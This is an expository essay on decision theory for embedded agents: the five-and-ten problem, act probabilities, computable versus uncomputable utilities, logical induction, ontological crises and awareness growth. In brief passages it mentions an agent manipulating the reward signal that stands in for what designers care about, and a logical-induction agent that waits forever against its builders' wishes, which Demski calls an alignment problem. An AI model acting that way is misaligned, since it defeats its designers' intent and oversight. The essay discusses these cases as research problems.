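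The agent can do worse than find no answer. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that has access to its own code and its environment's code, and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0". Suppose S has a proof and the program searches long enough to find it. The program then takes the $5. The first half of S is true because the environment pays out $5. The second half is also true, because in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the program does not take the $10. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the program can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, any formal system that can prove "if S has a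 proof, then S is true" can also prove S. S therefore has a proof, and the program finds it and takes the $5.

This program reasons with logical conditionals rather than desirabilities, so its mistake is not a direct objection to Jeffrey–Bolker theory. In that theory, a false condition leaves taking the $10 without a value, rather than giving it a value of 0. Both failures arise because the agent reasons about an act that its self-knowledge rules out.

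### Ways to give these acts a value

The most obvious remedy is to give every act some positive probability, since no program can be completely sure of its hardware. Every desirability would then be defined, but some of the values might not be sensible. Suppose an agent expects to take the $5 and thinks it would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would cost it $100 in repairs. The desirability of taking the $10 is then 10 − 100 = −90, so the agent takes the $5, as it expected to. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent always turns left because it thinks it would turn right only if it were malfunctioning.

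Causal decision theory seems to help here because it holds fixed whether a cosmic ray struck. The agent is nearly certain that none did, and an undamaged agent that takes the $10 gets $10. But the causal formula needs a desirability for "undamaged and takes the $10", and that event has no desirability in Bolker's algebra because this agent gives it a probability of zero. Savage's framework does supply a value, because it assigns consequences even to impossible combinations, a practice that looked extravagant in the omelette problem.

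Joyce proposes taking conditional probabilities as basic, which lets an agent in Jeffrey's framework have this number too. Someone who has irrevocably decided to take both of Newcomb's boxes can then still regard taking one as better news. But the proposal doesn't determine what such values should be. An agent whose conditional probabilities connect taking the $10 with a malfunction will still take the $5, without violating the rules of probability.

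An agent might learn from experience what its actions lead to. Demski and Garrabrant discuss epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action and learns what happens. The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it may treat those occasions as special and fail to apply what it learned to its ordinary choices. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. In the five-and-ten problem, an exploring agent would eventually take the $10 and find that it gets $10.

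By exploring, an agent learns the results of acting unpredictably, which may differ from the results of acting the same way as a settled policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may still hire an applicant who occasionally steals at random, because the interviewer can't foresee the thefts or thinks it pointless to punish them, but would reject one with a disposition to steal. An agent that learned the value of stealing from its random thefts would therefore overestimate the value of a policy of stealing.

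Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, a variant of Hutter's idealized agent AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. It treats its actions as inputs from outside the environment, much as Savage's theory does. Joint AIXI instead predicts actions and observations with a single distribution. That distribution gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent can always condition on its next action, and its expectations are evidential in character.

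The variant ensures that every expectation exists, but the expectations can be inaccurate because it can fail to learn even a very simple environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the predictions never settle on this rule. Their proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and they note that the agent itself might never choose such actions. Rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments.

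Wyeth and Hutter prefer a different approach using reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets an agent include its own policy among the hypotheses it considers. Meulemans and colleagues use the same device to show that their agents can predict one another consistently. These results concern agents with unlimited computing power, so programs that run on real computers need other methods.

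### May a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

Some philosophers think the problem arises earlier, as soon as the agent assigns a probability to an option it is still considering. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that such probabilities have no use, because an agent chooses the act it likes best, however likely it was to choose that act. The umbrella example supports him, since the act's probability of 0.4 cancelled out.

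Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds an argument about betting. Suppose an agent prefers the train to a flight, and somebody offers it a bet that pays $100 if it takes the train. The agent can buy the bet and then take the train, so it profits at any price below $100. If the price an agent will pay measures its confidence, this agent is certain to take the train. But then it no longer regards the flight as a serious possibility, so a rule for choosing between the two has no option left to exclude. Levi accepts that an agent can coherently have probabilities for its own options, but he thinks it can't use them in a decision the way probabilities are usually used.

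If Levi is right, a single algebra with probabilities for everything is unacceptable as a theory of deliberation, and Savage's separation of acts from states looks like a sensible limit on which events have probabilities in a given problem. Levi also questions Newcomb's problem. The usual story gives the probability of a choice given that it was predicted, but desirability requires the probability of the prediction given the choice. To calculate the second from the first, the agent must assign probabilities to the predictions, and this fixes the probability of its own choice. For example, if the agent is 99% likely to choose as predicted, whichever prediction was made, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that the predictor expected it to take one box, then it has about a 2% chance of taking one box. If it does, the chance that the box is full is 50%, not 99%.

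In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the link between bets and beliefs. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would probably lie awake if he stood to win a million dollars by sleeping. A bet can change the probability it is supposed to measure, and a bet on one's own choice is a clear example. Hájek also points out that an agent can be certain it will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational. Any program whose calculations take time can be in this position, and so can be uncertain about its choice until the calculations are finished.

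His most damaging objection is that an agent that can't assign probabilities to its own options can't assign them to many other events either. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not assign a probability to going to Iraq, he may not assign one to her worrying. An agent that affects much of its surroundings would lose many probabilities whenever it started to deliberate. Levi can still evaluate the options, because he allows probabilities for consequences given each option, and these yield the same expected utilities as Jeffrey's formula. But events that are compatible with more than one option would lose their values. For example, the walker's value of 2.4 for "It rains" depended on her assigning a probability of 0.4 to taking the umbrella.

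Joyce also defends act probabilities. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), he argues that causal decision theory doesn't require agents to predict their own acts, but that the ability to have beliefs about them is essential to human freedom. Such beliefs are unusual because holding them can make them true. In 2002 he agreed with Spohn that they play no part in justifying a choice, but his 2009 lecture describes a case where they do affect how an agent should evaluate its options.

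In the philosopher Andy Egan's case, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Hitting him has a utility of 10, missing has −10 and refraining has 0. Thirty per cent of people have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. At first, shooting has a causal expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the agent leans towards it. But people who shoot have a 75% chance of having the lesion, and at that probability the expected utility of shooting is −5. If the agent decides against shooting, the lesion becomes unlikely, and shooting again has a higher expected utility than refraining.

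Egan thinks that causal decision theory recommends shooting here and is therefore wrong. Joyce replies that the agent shouldn't act on its first calculation, because its growing inclination to shoot is evidence about the lesion. The agent should keep revising the probability of the lesion until it reaches one half, at which point both options are worth 0. Under Joyce's preferred method of revision, the agent then gives shooting a probability of 0.4. Spohn's claim that act probabilities play no role fails in this case, even though the decision rule is causal. Savage's framework doesn't include act probabilities, although a separate procedure could revise the probability of the lesion directly whenever the agent's preference changed.

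Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of the dispute over whether agents can assign probabilities to their own choices is about words. Ramsey measured beliefs by bets, so on his definition an agent has no degree of belief about the choice it is making. Joyce counts a strengthening intention as a kind of belief, which gives the agent a probability for its choice. Both accept that a deliberating agent may set aside evidence about what it is likely to do, and Joyce agrees that "I will probably do it, so I should" is bad reasoning. Liu and Price add that a phone assistant that predicts its owner's behaviour could supply the missing probabilities.

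In an AI system, the assistant may be part of the agent. Meulemans and colleagues note that agents built on foundation models already predict actions and observations jointly, so a designer can read off a probability for each action, whether or not that probability counts as a belief. The designer must separately choose whether the agent should condition on its action or hold the state fixed, and what it should do about actions to which it gives no probability.

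## Values that can be computed for events but not for worlds

A real program has to calculate the values it acts on. For some agents, a short program can calculate the value of every event that a finite amount of observation could settle, but no program can calculate the utility of every world.

### Why a computable utility function must be continuous

Let a world be an infinite history with one entry per day and finitely many possible entries for each day. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* calls a utility function u on such histories computable if some program, given any history and any margin of error, can read finitely many days and output a number within that margin of the history's utility.

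Discounted rewards are an easy case. Suppose each day brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the reward on day t is multiplied by 1/2^t. After ten days, all later rewards together can add at most 1/1,024, so a program that allows an error of 0.001 can stop there.

Suppose the program stops after reading 1,000 days of some history. It reads the same entries and prints the same number for any other history with the same first 1,000 days. The two histories' utilities are both within the margin of that number, so they are within twice the margin of each other. A computable utility function is therefore continuous, meaning that histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal utilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, use a stronger standard result. For each margin, a program can calculate a single number of days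 that is enough for every history.

### The button

Demski's example of a utility function that breaks this rule is the procrastination paradox. An agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. On any given day it loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but if it always waits, it gets −10.

Suppose a program could calculate this utility to within 1. Given the history in which the agent never presses the button, it would have to print a number between −11 and −9 after reading, say, 1,000 days. A history in which the first press comes on day 1,001 has the same first 1,000 days, so the program would print the same number for it, but the correct answer is 10. The same problem arises however many days the program reads before printing.

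The values of events are easy to calculate. Demski supposes that the first press falls on day t with probability 2^−(t+1), which leaves a probability of 1/2 for never. After n days without a press, the remaining probability of a press is 2^−(n+1), so the chance of an eventual press is

2^−(n+1) / (2^−(n+1) + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2^n),

and V is 10 times this chance minus 10 times the chance of never.

| Days without a press | Chance of an eventual press | V |
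| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | about −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | about −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | about −9.98 |

The averaging formula then gives the value of any other event about finitely many days. The agent can also act on these values, pressing today because that is worth 10 and waiting is worth about −3.3.

A utility function u exists here and gives the same ranking as V, but only V can be computed. In the dart example, changing u at a single world did not affect the values of events, because each exact position had probability zero. Here the troublesome history has probability 1/2, so its utility must be −10 to give events the right values.

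The difference matters less in practice, because a program could read the first 20 days of a history and print −10 if it found no press. It would be wrong only if the first press came later, which has a probability of about one in two million. The utility function is therefore computable on average, although not for every history.

Demski suspected that computable values for events need not come from any computable utility function, but said he hadn't shown it in detail. *Computability of the Radon-Nikodym derivative* (Hoyrup, Rojas and Weihrauch, 2011) had already given a construction that yields a stronger example than the button. In a slightly simplified version, somebody tosses a fair coin forever. The number of tails before the first head, n, selects program n from a list of all programs. If program n runs forever, the history has utility 1/2. If it halts after k steps, the utility is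 1 if the kth toss after the first head is tails and 0 if it is heads.

To evaluate an event that specifies the first 50 tosses, a program needs to run the selected program for at most 50 steps. If the deciding toss is among the 50, the value is 1 or 0. Otherwise the value is 1/2, either because a fair toss is still to come or because the selected program never halts, and there is no need to find out which. But calculating u for a whole history requires determining whether the selected program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case. Allowing a small average error doesn't help. Among the histories that select program n, u is always 1/2 if the program runs forever and never 1/2 if it halts, so a good enough approximation would show whether it halts.

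### Moving the difficulty into the probabilities

One commenter on Demski's essay thought that the button looked difficult only because Demski had chosen a bad set of worlds. The agent doesn't care when it presses the button, so two outcomes are enough, "pressed" with utility 10 and "never pressed" with utility −10. A program can calculate that function. Estimating the probability of "pressed" is the hard part, and Demski's agent has to do that too.

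Demski replied that an agent builds its concepts around what it perceives, and it can perceive only whether somebody has pressed the button so far. He then added a reward for each day to the example, so two outcomes were no longer enough. A program can calculate each reward from that day's record, and the rewards are discounted so that together they never outweigh the button.

The commenter's method still works if each history starts with an extra entry that is 1 if a press ever occurs and 0 if not. A program can read that entry and then add up the rewards. In another reply, Demski had objected that this encoding allows a description that begins with 1 but contains no press on any day, which matches no real history. He challenged readers to find an encoding that allows only descriptions of real histories.

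No encoding can meet the challenge if programs can read both the utility and each day's record from the encoding. For every n, some description has the utility of a history in which the button is pressed, but shows no press in the first n days. By the compactness argument used for the Stone space, some description then has that utility and shows no press on any day. This description corresponds to the strange world that the Stone space added to ordinary histories.

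The sceptic can go further by taking any agent with bounded values, rescaling those values to lie between 0 and 1, and adding an event called "win" whose probability given A is V(A). The averaging formula guarantees that these probabilities are consistent. If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, the agent maximizes expected utility, and any program that can calculate P and V can calculate everything the agent needs. This works even for the example with the list of programs.

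But the "probability of winning" is just the same quantity as desirability. To get a computable utility function this way, the sceptic has to deny that a complete history settles how good things are, because when the selected program runs forever, the chance of a win is 1/2 even given every toss. So desirabilities are computationally equivalent to a utility function on "win" and "lose", but not to one on histories.

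Expected-utility theory also doesn't require u to be computable, and Demski grants that a designer using ordinary probability theory could likewise require only that expectations be computable. Several commenters thought it absurd to require a computable u, since someone may want a certain program to halt.

### When the values of events are uncomputable too

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, asked in a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* how often u is uncomputable while all the relevant expectations are computable. Demski had assumed convenient probabilities for the first press. In Kosoy's alternative, coin tosses at the beginning of time select a random program, and the button is pressed on day n if that program halts at step n.

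We can still forecast any finite number of days. To find the probability of a press in the first 100 days, we run every relevant program for 100 steps and add up the probabilities of those that halt. But the probability that a press *ever* occurs is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, which no program can calculate to arbitrary precision. Suppose we have found halting programs with a total probability of 0.3 and proved that others, with a total probability of 0.2, run forever. The button problem is then worth somewhere between −4 and 6. Further searching may narrow this range, but no method can make it arbitrarily narrow, since that would solve the halting problem.

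Kosoy's example refutes the idea that putting values on events always makes them computable. Demski's version of the theory can still give a computable value in this example because it drops countable additivity, so the daily probabilities no longer determine the probability of an eventual press. An agent could forecast every day correctly and still be certain that every program eventually halts, which would make the button problem worth exactly 10. Its beliefs would be coherent and easy to calculate, but wrong about every program that runs forever.

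Conditioning on evidence can also make values uncomputable. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs two quantities whose joint distribution is computable, although the distribution of the first given the second encodes the halting problem. *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (2016) gives a simpler example. If a gauge reads exactly zero, a second quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between α and 1, where α is a number, such as Chaitin's constant, that a program can approximate from below but cannot compute. If the agent's utility equals the second quantity, the reading is worth (1 + α)/2, which is also uncomputable.

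These two results threaten Jeffrey–Bolker theory less than Kosoy's example does. Bolker's algebra excludes exact readings on a continuous scale because they have probability zero. A rounded reading has positive probability, so an agent can condition on it by division. Ackerman and colleagues also prove that conditioning becomes computable when sufficiently smooth, independent noise affects the measurement, as it does in many sensors.

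### Are such values worth accommodating?

Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs discontinuous utility functions, and would rather understand the computable case thoroughly first. One reason is that an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no best policy. Suppose pressing the button on day t is worth 10 − 1/t and never pressing it is worth −10. Pressing a day later is always better, but the limit of pressing later and later is never pressing, which is the worst result.

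Yang and colleagues give an engineering reason. They ask which objectives are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to do well on an objective. An objective is PAC-learnable if an algorithm can get within any chosen margin of the best policy, with any chosen confidence short of certainty, after a number of trials fixed in advance. That number may depend on the margin, the confidence and the size of the environment, but not on how the environment works, which the learner doesn't know. Yang and colleagues prove that every computable objective is PAC-learnable, because for any margin the program can calculate how many days matter and treat the problem as finite.

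They had shown earlier that infinite-horizon objectives in linear temporal logic, a language with words for "always" and "eventually", are not learnable in this sense. Suppose the objective is "eventually press the button", and one machine has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it each day while another never presses it. If they run forever, the first is worth 10 and the second −10, but telling them apart takes about a million days. The daily chance could be arbitrarily small, so no number of trials fixed in advance is enough.

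Several published methods avoid the problem by discounting. For example, a first press on day t could be worth −10 + 20 × 0.999^t. This function is computable, but it describes different preferences. A press on day 1,000 is now worth about −2.6, and one on day 10,000 is hardly better than never pressing.

Demski keeps discontinuous values because some human preferences may have this form, and he thinks a theory of rational preference shouldn't rule them out in advance. Where no best policy exists, he would aim to limit how much an agent loses through its mistakes, though he says he has done nothing to validate this hope. I think Kosoy's case is better advice for somebody designing an objective today, but it doesn't show that people have no such preferences. The difficulty of learning favours neither framework, because an agent that stores values for events can always calculate its estimates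 for the two machines but is no better at finding out which machine it has.

### Values as prices

Demski's preferred theory replaces Bolker's axioms with logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day, an algorithm sets prices while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm meets the criterion by simulating more and more traders and finding prices at which their combined trades earn almost nothing.

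Prices also give expectations. To estimate a quantity between 0 and 1 on day n, the method averages the prices of "it is more than 0", "it is more than 1/n", "it is more than 2/n" and so on. The quantity must be defined, but it need not be computable. For example, it could be 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. The agent's value for its situation is then 20 times this expectation, minus 10.

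The criterion guarantees that all prices converge and that the final prices obey the laws of probability. Expectations converge too, each to an average over all the complete theories consistent with the axioms, so the sceptic again gets a set of worlds and a utility function. Along the way, the agent learns not to expect its estimates to move in a predictable direction. It also learns many patterns long before it can prove the individual cases. For example, if a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the agent comes to expect one of these outputs for new inputs without running the program.

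The guarantees are weaker for programs that never halt. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the agent learns not to expect such a program to halt within any computable time limit, such as 2^n steps on day n. But if the axioms can't prove that the program runs forever, the probability that it ever halts stays above zero.

An agent can therefore postpone something forever without being incoherent. Suppose pressing the button is worth 10 now and 20 after a certain program has finished, and never pressing it is worth −10. The program actually runs forever, but the agent can't prove this, and its probability that the program will finish settles at 0.8, which the criterion allows. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14, which is more than 10, so the agent waits. The calculation is the same every day after that, so the agent never presses the button. It thinks it will probably press it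 one day, but it doesn't expect to do so by any date it can calculate.

Demski accepts this consequence. With the original button, any doubt about pressing later makes the agent press now, but when waiting has a real benefit, an agent based on logical induction may wait forever. He compares its belief that it will stop waiting to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which is false of the ordinary numbers but logically consistent. The agent's builders might strongly object to the endless waiting, so he counts it as an alignment problem and suggests correcting it with human feedback. If people watching would tell the agent to press now, it should learn to give their judgement weight.

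Kosoy was not convinced that logical induction solves these problems, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is not a method for making decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, have since proposed a theory of choice for agents that can't work out every logical consequence of what they know. Such an agent tests each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose predictions of high reward come true. That should help when rewards arrive, but no test can ever refute a prediction that somebody will press a button eventually, with no deadline.

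### Computable but unaffordable

A calculation that a program could finish in principle may still take longer than the age of the universe. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula gives the time their method, logical induction, will take to become confident of each provable statement. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory doesn't provide effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks.

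It also points out that estimates made with limited computation can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent that hasn't yet learned how "and" works gives "A and B" a probability of 0.12 and B a probability of 0.01. Dividing the first by the second would make A 1,200% likely given B, so they cap the result at 100%. A desirability calculated from such numbers could be just as absurd. Demski acknowledges that the values of events can be very difficult to keep coherent, and extremely hard to calculate when the probabilities are complicated.

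Events can even be harder to evaluate than worlds. Suppose a hundred independent yes-or-no questions describe the world, each answer is equally likely, and utility is 1 if the first answer is yes and 0 if it is no. We can calculate a world's utility by reading one answer. The value of an event is the proportion of its worlds where the first answer is yes. This proportion is easy to calculate for "the fifth answer is no", but an event may combine hundreds of conditions on the answers, and no known method stays fast for all such events as the number of questions grows. Even checking whether the event is possible can be hard.

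A common shortcut is to draw worlds at random, keep those in which the event is true, and average their utilities. If utilities lie between −10 and 10, averaging 10,000 such worlds gives a typical error of at most 0.1, however many worlds there are. But if the event has a probability of one in a million, finding them takes about ten billion draws. The shortcut also requires a utility function on worlds that is quick to calculate, so in this case the agent gets values for events that are practical to compute by starting from outcomes.

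## Values when the agent's concepts change

The agents discussed so far keep the concepts they started with, but an AI that learns physics may not. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an early account of this problem, using an example in which programmers want an agent to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent models the world with classical physics, so they define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and the old utility function assigns no number to the new model's states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis (an ontology is a model of what exists). An agent that values people or diamonds would have the same problem if its new physics described only fields.

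A designer can avoid the crisis by defining utility on the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. Hutter's AIXI does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and an agent may manipulate a signal that only stands in for it.

He proposes translating the utility function instead. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search gives each of the five a probability distribution over the old four, chosen so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible. The search matches the ends with the ends, the second square with the old second, and the fourth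 with the old third. It divides the middle square about equally between the old second and third.

The utility of each new square is the average of the old utilities, weighted by that square's distribution over the old squares. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1, and the other squares get 0. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four old squares, the new middle square would have a utility of about 0.5 and the new fourth square a utility of 1.

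This calculation would work just as well with desirabilities. It rests on the assumption that a new state is worth whatever the old states it resembles were worth, and neither theory provides that assumption. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones.

### Can an agent always add more detail?

Demski blames the problem on making utility a function of complete physical descriptions of the world. People don't seem to work this way, since someone can learn about quarks without changing how much she values her friends. He thinks agents never finish describing a world, because they can always add another fact, and that Bolker's atomless algebra, which has no final list of worlds, is a reasonable model of this.

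Demski is right that an agent can value "my friend is happy" without knowing what friends are made of. But an atomless algebra doesn't describe how an agent acquires a concept. If the algebra contains events about quarks, Bolker's ordering axiom requires the agent to have ranked them already. If it doesn't, the theory has no rule for adding them. Steele and Stefánsson observe in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that Savage and Jeffrey developed their models for agents who are aware of every relevant possibility.

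Steele and Stefánsson's own model is inspired by Jeffrey but has no atomless algebra. The agent has a finite list of basic propositions, and each possibility specifies which of them are true. When the agent thinks of another proposition, the list grows. So at any moment the agent has a set of worlds that is complete by its current standards. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have modelled the same process in a framework based on Savage's, and neither approach needs a final list of worlds.

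### Splitting one event

Suppose an agent values receiving a diamond at 4. It then learns that some diamonds come from mines and others from laboratories, and it thinks that a diamond it received would have a 1/4 chance of being mined. If the value of receiving a diamond stays at 4, the averaging formula requires

1/4 × V(mined) + 3/4 × V(laboratory-grown) = 4.

Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy this equation.

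| V(mined) | V(laboratory-grown) | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| −8 | 8 | 4 |

An agent with utilities over outcomes faces the same problem as one with desirabilities over events. Suppose "receives a diamond" was an outcome with utility 4. Once the agent distinguishes mined diamonds from laboratory-grown ones, that outcome becomes a gamble with a 1/4 chance of a mined diamond and a 3/4 chance of a laboratory-grown one. The agent values the gamble at 4 only if the two new utilities, weighted by these probabilities, average 4. Neither theory determines whether the agent should prefer mined diamonds, so that information has to come from experience, from the designers or from the people the agent works for.

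The frameworks do differ in which values they store. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, "receives a diamond" is still an event with a value of 4, and the agent can go on using that value until the distinction matters. A utility function defined on the new outcomes doesn't assign that event a value. Bradley considers it an advantage of Jeffrey's theory that the same decision can be described coarsely or finely. But a programmer who prefers utility functions can store the 4 as an expected utility, so the advantage is one of convenience.

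The value of 4 for "receives a diamond" may also have to change. If the agent had been picturing a mined diamond, learning that diamonds can be made in laboratories might lower that value to 3.

### What should stay the same?

When an agent comes to consider new possibilities, philosophers call this awareness growth. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy a flat has considered only whether her rent will rise. If she then thinks of interest rates, her awareness grows by refinement, because each of her old possibilities splits according to whether rates go up. If she realizes that her landlord might sell the flat she rents, she has found a possibility that is incompatible with all the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson call this expansion.

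Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for both cases, called Reverse Bayesianism. The agent should keep the ratios between the probabilities of incompatible events it had already considered. If the tenant thought noisy neighbours twice as likely as quiet ones, she should still think so after she realizes that the landlord may sell. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* argues that the general version of the rule, which Bradley endorses, fails and that no plausible restriction would repair it. Steele and Stefánsson also reject it as a general rule, because a new possibility may be evidence about the old ones. For example, the tenant might realize that a buyer could let the building to students, which makes noisy neighbours more likely.

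They defend a weaker principle for agents who expect their awareness to grow and expect nothing else to change. Such an agent's present probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Someone may give sunshine a probability of 0.4 while expecting to revise this to 0.6 or 0.2, each with a chance of one half. But she shouldn't expect the revision to be upwards on average, because a bookmaker could then offer her bets that guarantee her a loss. Similarly, they hold that an agent shouldn't predict that greater awareness will reverse its preference between two options. An agent that predicted this would be willing to pay now to prevent its more aware later self from choosing. These principles constrain the average of the new numbers but still don't select a row of the diamond table.

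We can treat expansion as refinement if the agent starts with a catch-all event, "something I haven't thought of". Critics object that the agent has no basis for giving this event a probability. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), de Canson argues that the objection fails and that all awareness growth is refinement, an increase in the ability to tell possibilities apart. Even if she is right about probability, the agent also needs a value for the catch-all. That value would be a desirability in Jeffrey–Bolker theory and a utility in expected-utility theory, but neither theory determines the number.

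### Refining before choosing

An agent might look for new distinctions deliberately. London and Mohseni (2025) extend Jeffrey–Bolker theory in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* to ask when this is worthwhile. Their agent has a coarse list of acts and can split an act A into "A and B1" and "A and B2", without knowing beforehand what each part will be worth. They assume that the present value of A equals the value the agent expects A to have after the split, and they call this assumption the refinement reflection principle. They also assume that the agent thinks the parts might differ in value.

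Under these assumptions, refining the best available act before choosing has a strictly positive expected value. Suppose buying a diamond is the best act and is worth 4. The agent thinks there is an even chance that, on reflection, mined and laboratory-grown diamonds will be worth 10 and 2, and an even chance that both will be worth 4. With weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the average is 4 in either case, so the reflection principle holds. But after reflecting, the agent can order whichever kind is better, so the expected value of its choice is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The proof relies on the fact that the larger of two numbers is never less than their weighted average, and exceeds it if they differ. If each refinement has a fixed cost and the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero, the agent should continue until the next gain would be less than the cost.

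The agent gains only if it can choose between the parts. If the shop picks the stone, an agent that discovers the values 10 and 2 still gets 4 on average from buying one. London and Mohseni give the agent this choice by treating each part as an act.

The paper makes a slip in defining what the agent maximizes. It sets up the comparison by defining an act's value as its probability times its desirability (written U), but the theorem and its proof use desirability alone. The theorem would be false for the product. Suppose buying a diamond has desirability 4 and the agent gives it a probability of 0.4, so the product is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Splitting the act into parts with desirabilities 10 and 2 gives products of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The best product falls from 1.6 to 1, although the agent can now get 10 instead of 4.

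They also overstate how far preferences determine the numbers. According to a footnote, desirabilities are unique except for their unit and zero, with a compensating rescaling of the probabilities. Bolker's theorem usually allows more variation, as the two tenants waiting for news of their rent showed. This matters for the reflection principle because the agent's beliefs about what refinement will reveal come from a separate probability distribution. Suppose the neutral tenant thinks that an option worth 0 is equally likely to turn out, on reflection, to be worth 1 or −1. She satisfies the principle. On the cautious tenant's scale, these two values are 2/3 and −2, which average −2/3 at even chances, so the principle fails. The two tenants rank all events alike, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether an agent meets the theorem's conditions.

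London and Mohseni chose Jeffrey–Bolker theory because its algebra already contains every more detailed description of an act. They suspect that similar results hold in the frameworks of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern, but leave this for others to develop. For the theorem about a single agent, their suspicion is easy to confirm. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, we can treat the unrefined act as a lottery between its two versions. The lottery's expected utility is the weighted average of theirs, so the better version is worth at least as much as the lottery. In Savage's framework, the states would have to specify which version the agent would otherwise have performed. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer assigning values to events.

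### Refinement between two agents

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If a player splits one of her moves into two versions, both players may turn out to prefer the same version. She then never plays the other one, and the players' payoffs no longer cancel out. London and Mohseni state a theorem that such a split raises the expected combined payoff in the best equilibrium, provided the players think it possible that the changes in their payoffs are not perfectly opposed. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The theorem doesn't apply to games such as chess, whose rules keep them zero-sum.

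The proof relies on a stronger assumption, that the changes don't even tend to be opposed, and the result can reverse without it. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose one player discovers two ways of showing heads. One raises her payoff by 0.1 and lowers her opponent's by 0.2, and the other does the opposite, though nobody knows beforehand which is which. In equilibrium she uses only the version that favours her, and the combined payoff falls from 0 to −0.05. Adding a little random variation, so that the changes aren't perfectly opposed, makes almost no difference.

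London and Mohseni's bargaining result starts with an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. While they think only of dividing the fruit, a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. Then they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Each can have everything they care about, and in this extreme case both payoffs double. London and Mohseni generalize the example using Nash's bargaining solution, which selects the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains. According to their theorem, both sides expect to benefit from refinement if they might weigh the parts of the resource differently.

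The proof assumes that making new agreements possible never lowers either side's payoff, which Nash's solution doesn't guarantee. Suppose the best existing agreement gives each side 0.75, and a new one gives them 1 and 0.7. The product of the payoffs rises from about 0.56 to 0.7, so Nash's solution is the new agreement, which leaves the second side worse off. The theorem may still hold for the symmetric situations it covers, but it needs a different proof. Both results about games use only the players' payoffs, which could equally be expected utilities or desirabilities.

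### Kosoy's alternatives

Kosoy agrees with Demski that ontology is a real problem and that utility shouldn't depend on a microscopic description of the universe, but sees no need to abandon utility functions. A designer can define utility over macroscopic concepts instead. If an agent cares about people, its utility function includes a model of what a person is, and whatever fits the model counts as a person. When the agent learns about cells or quarks, it forms more detailed hypotheses about how the things in the model behave, but its utility function stays the same.

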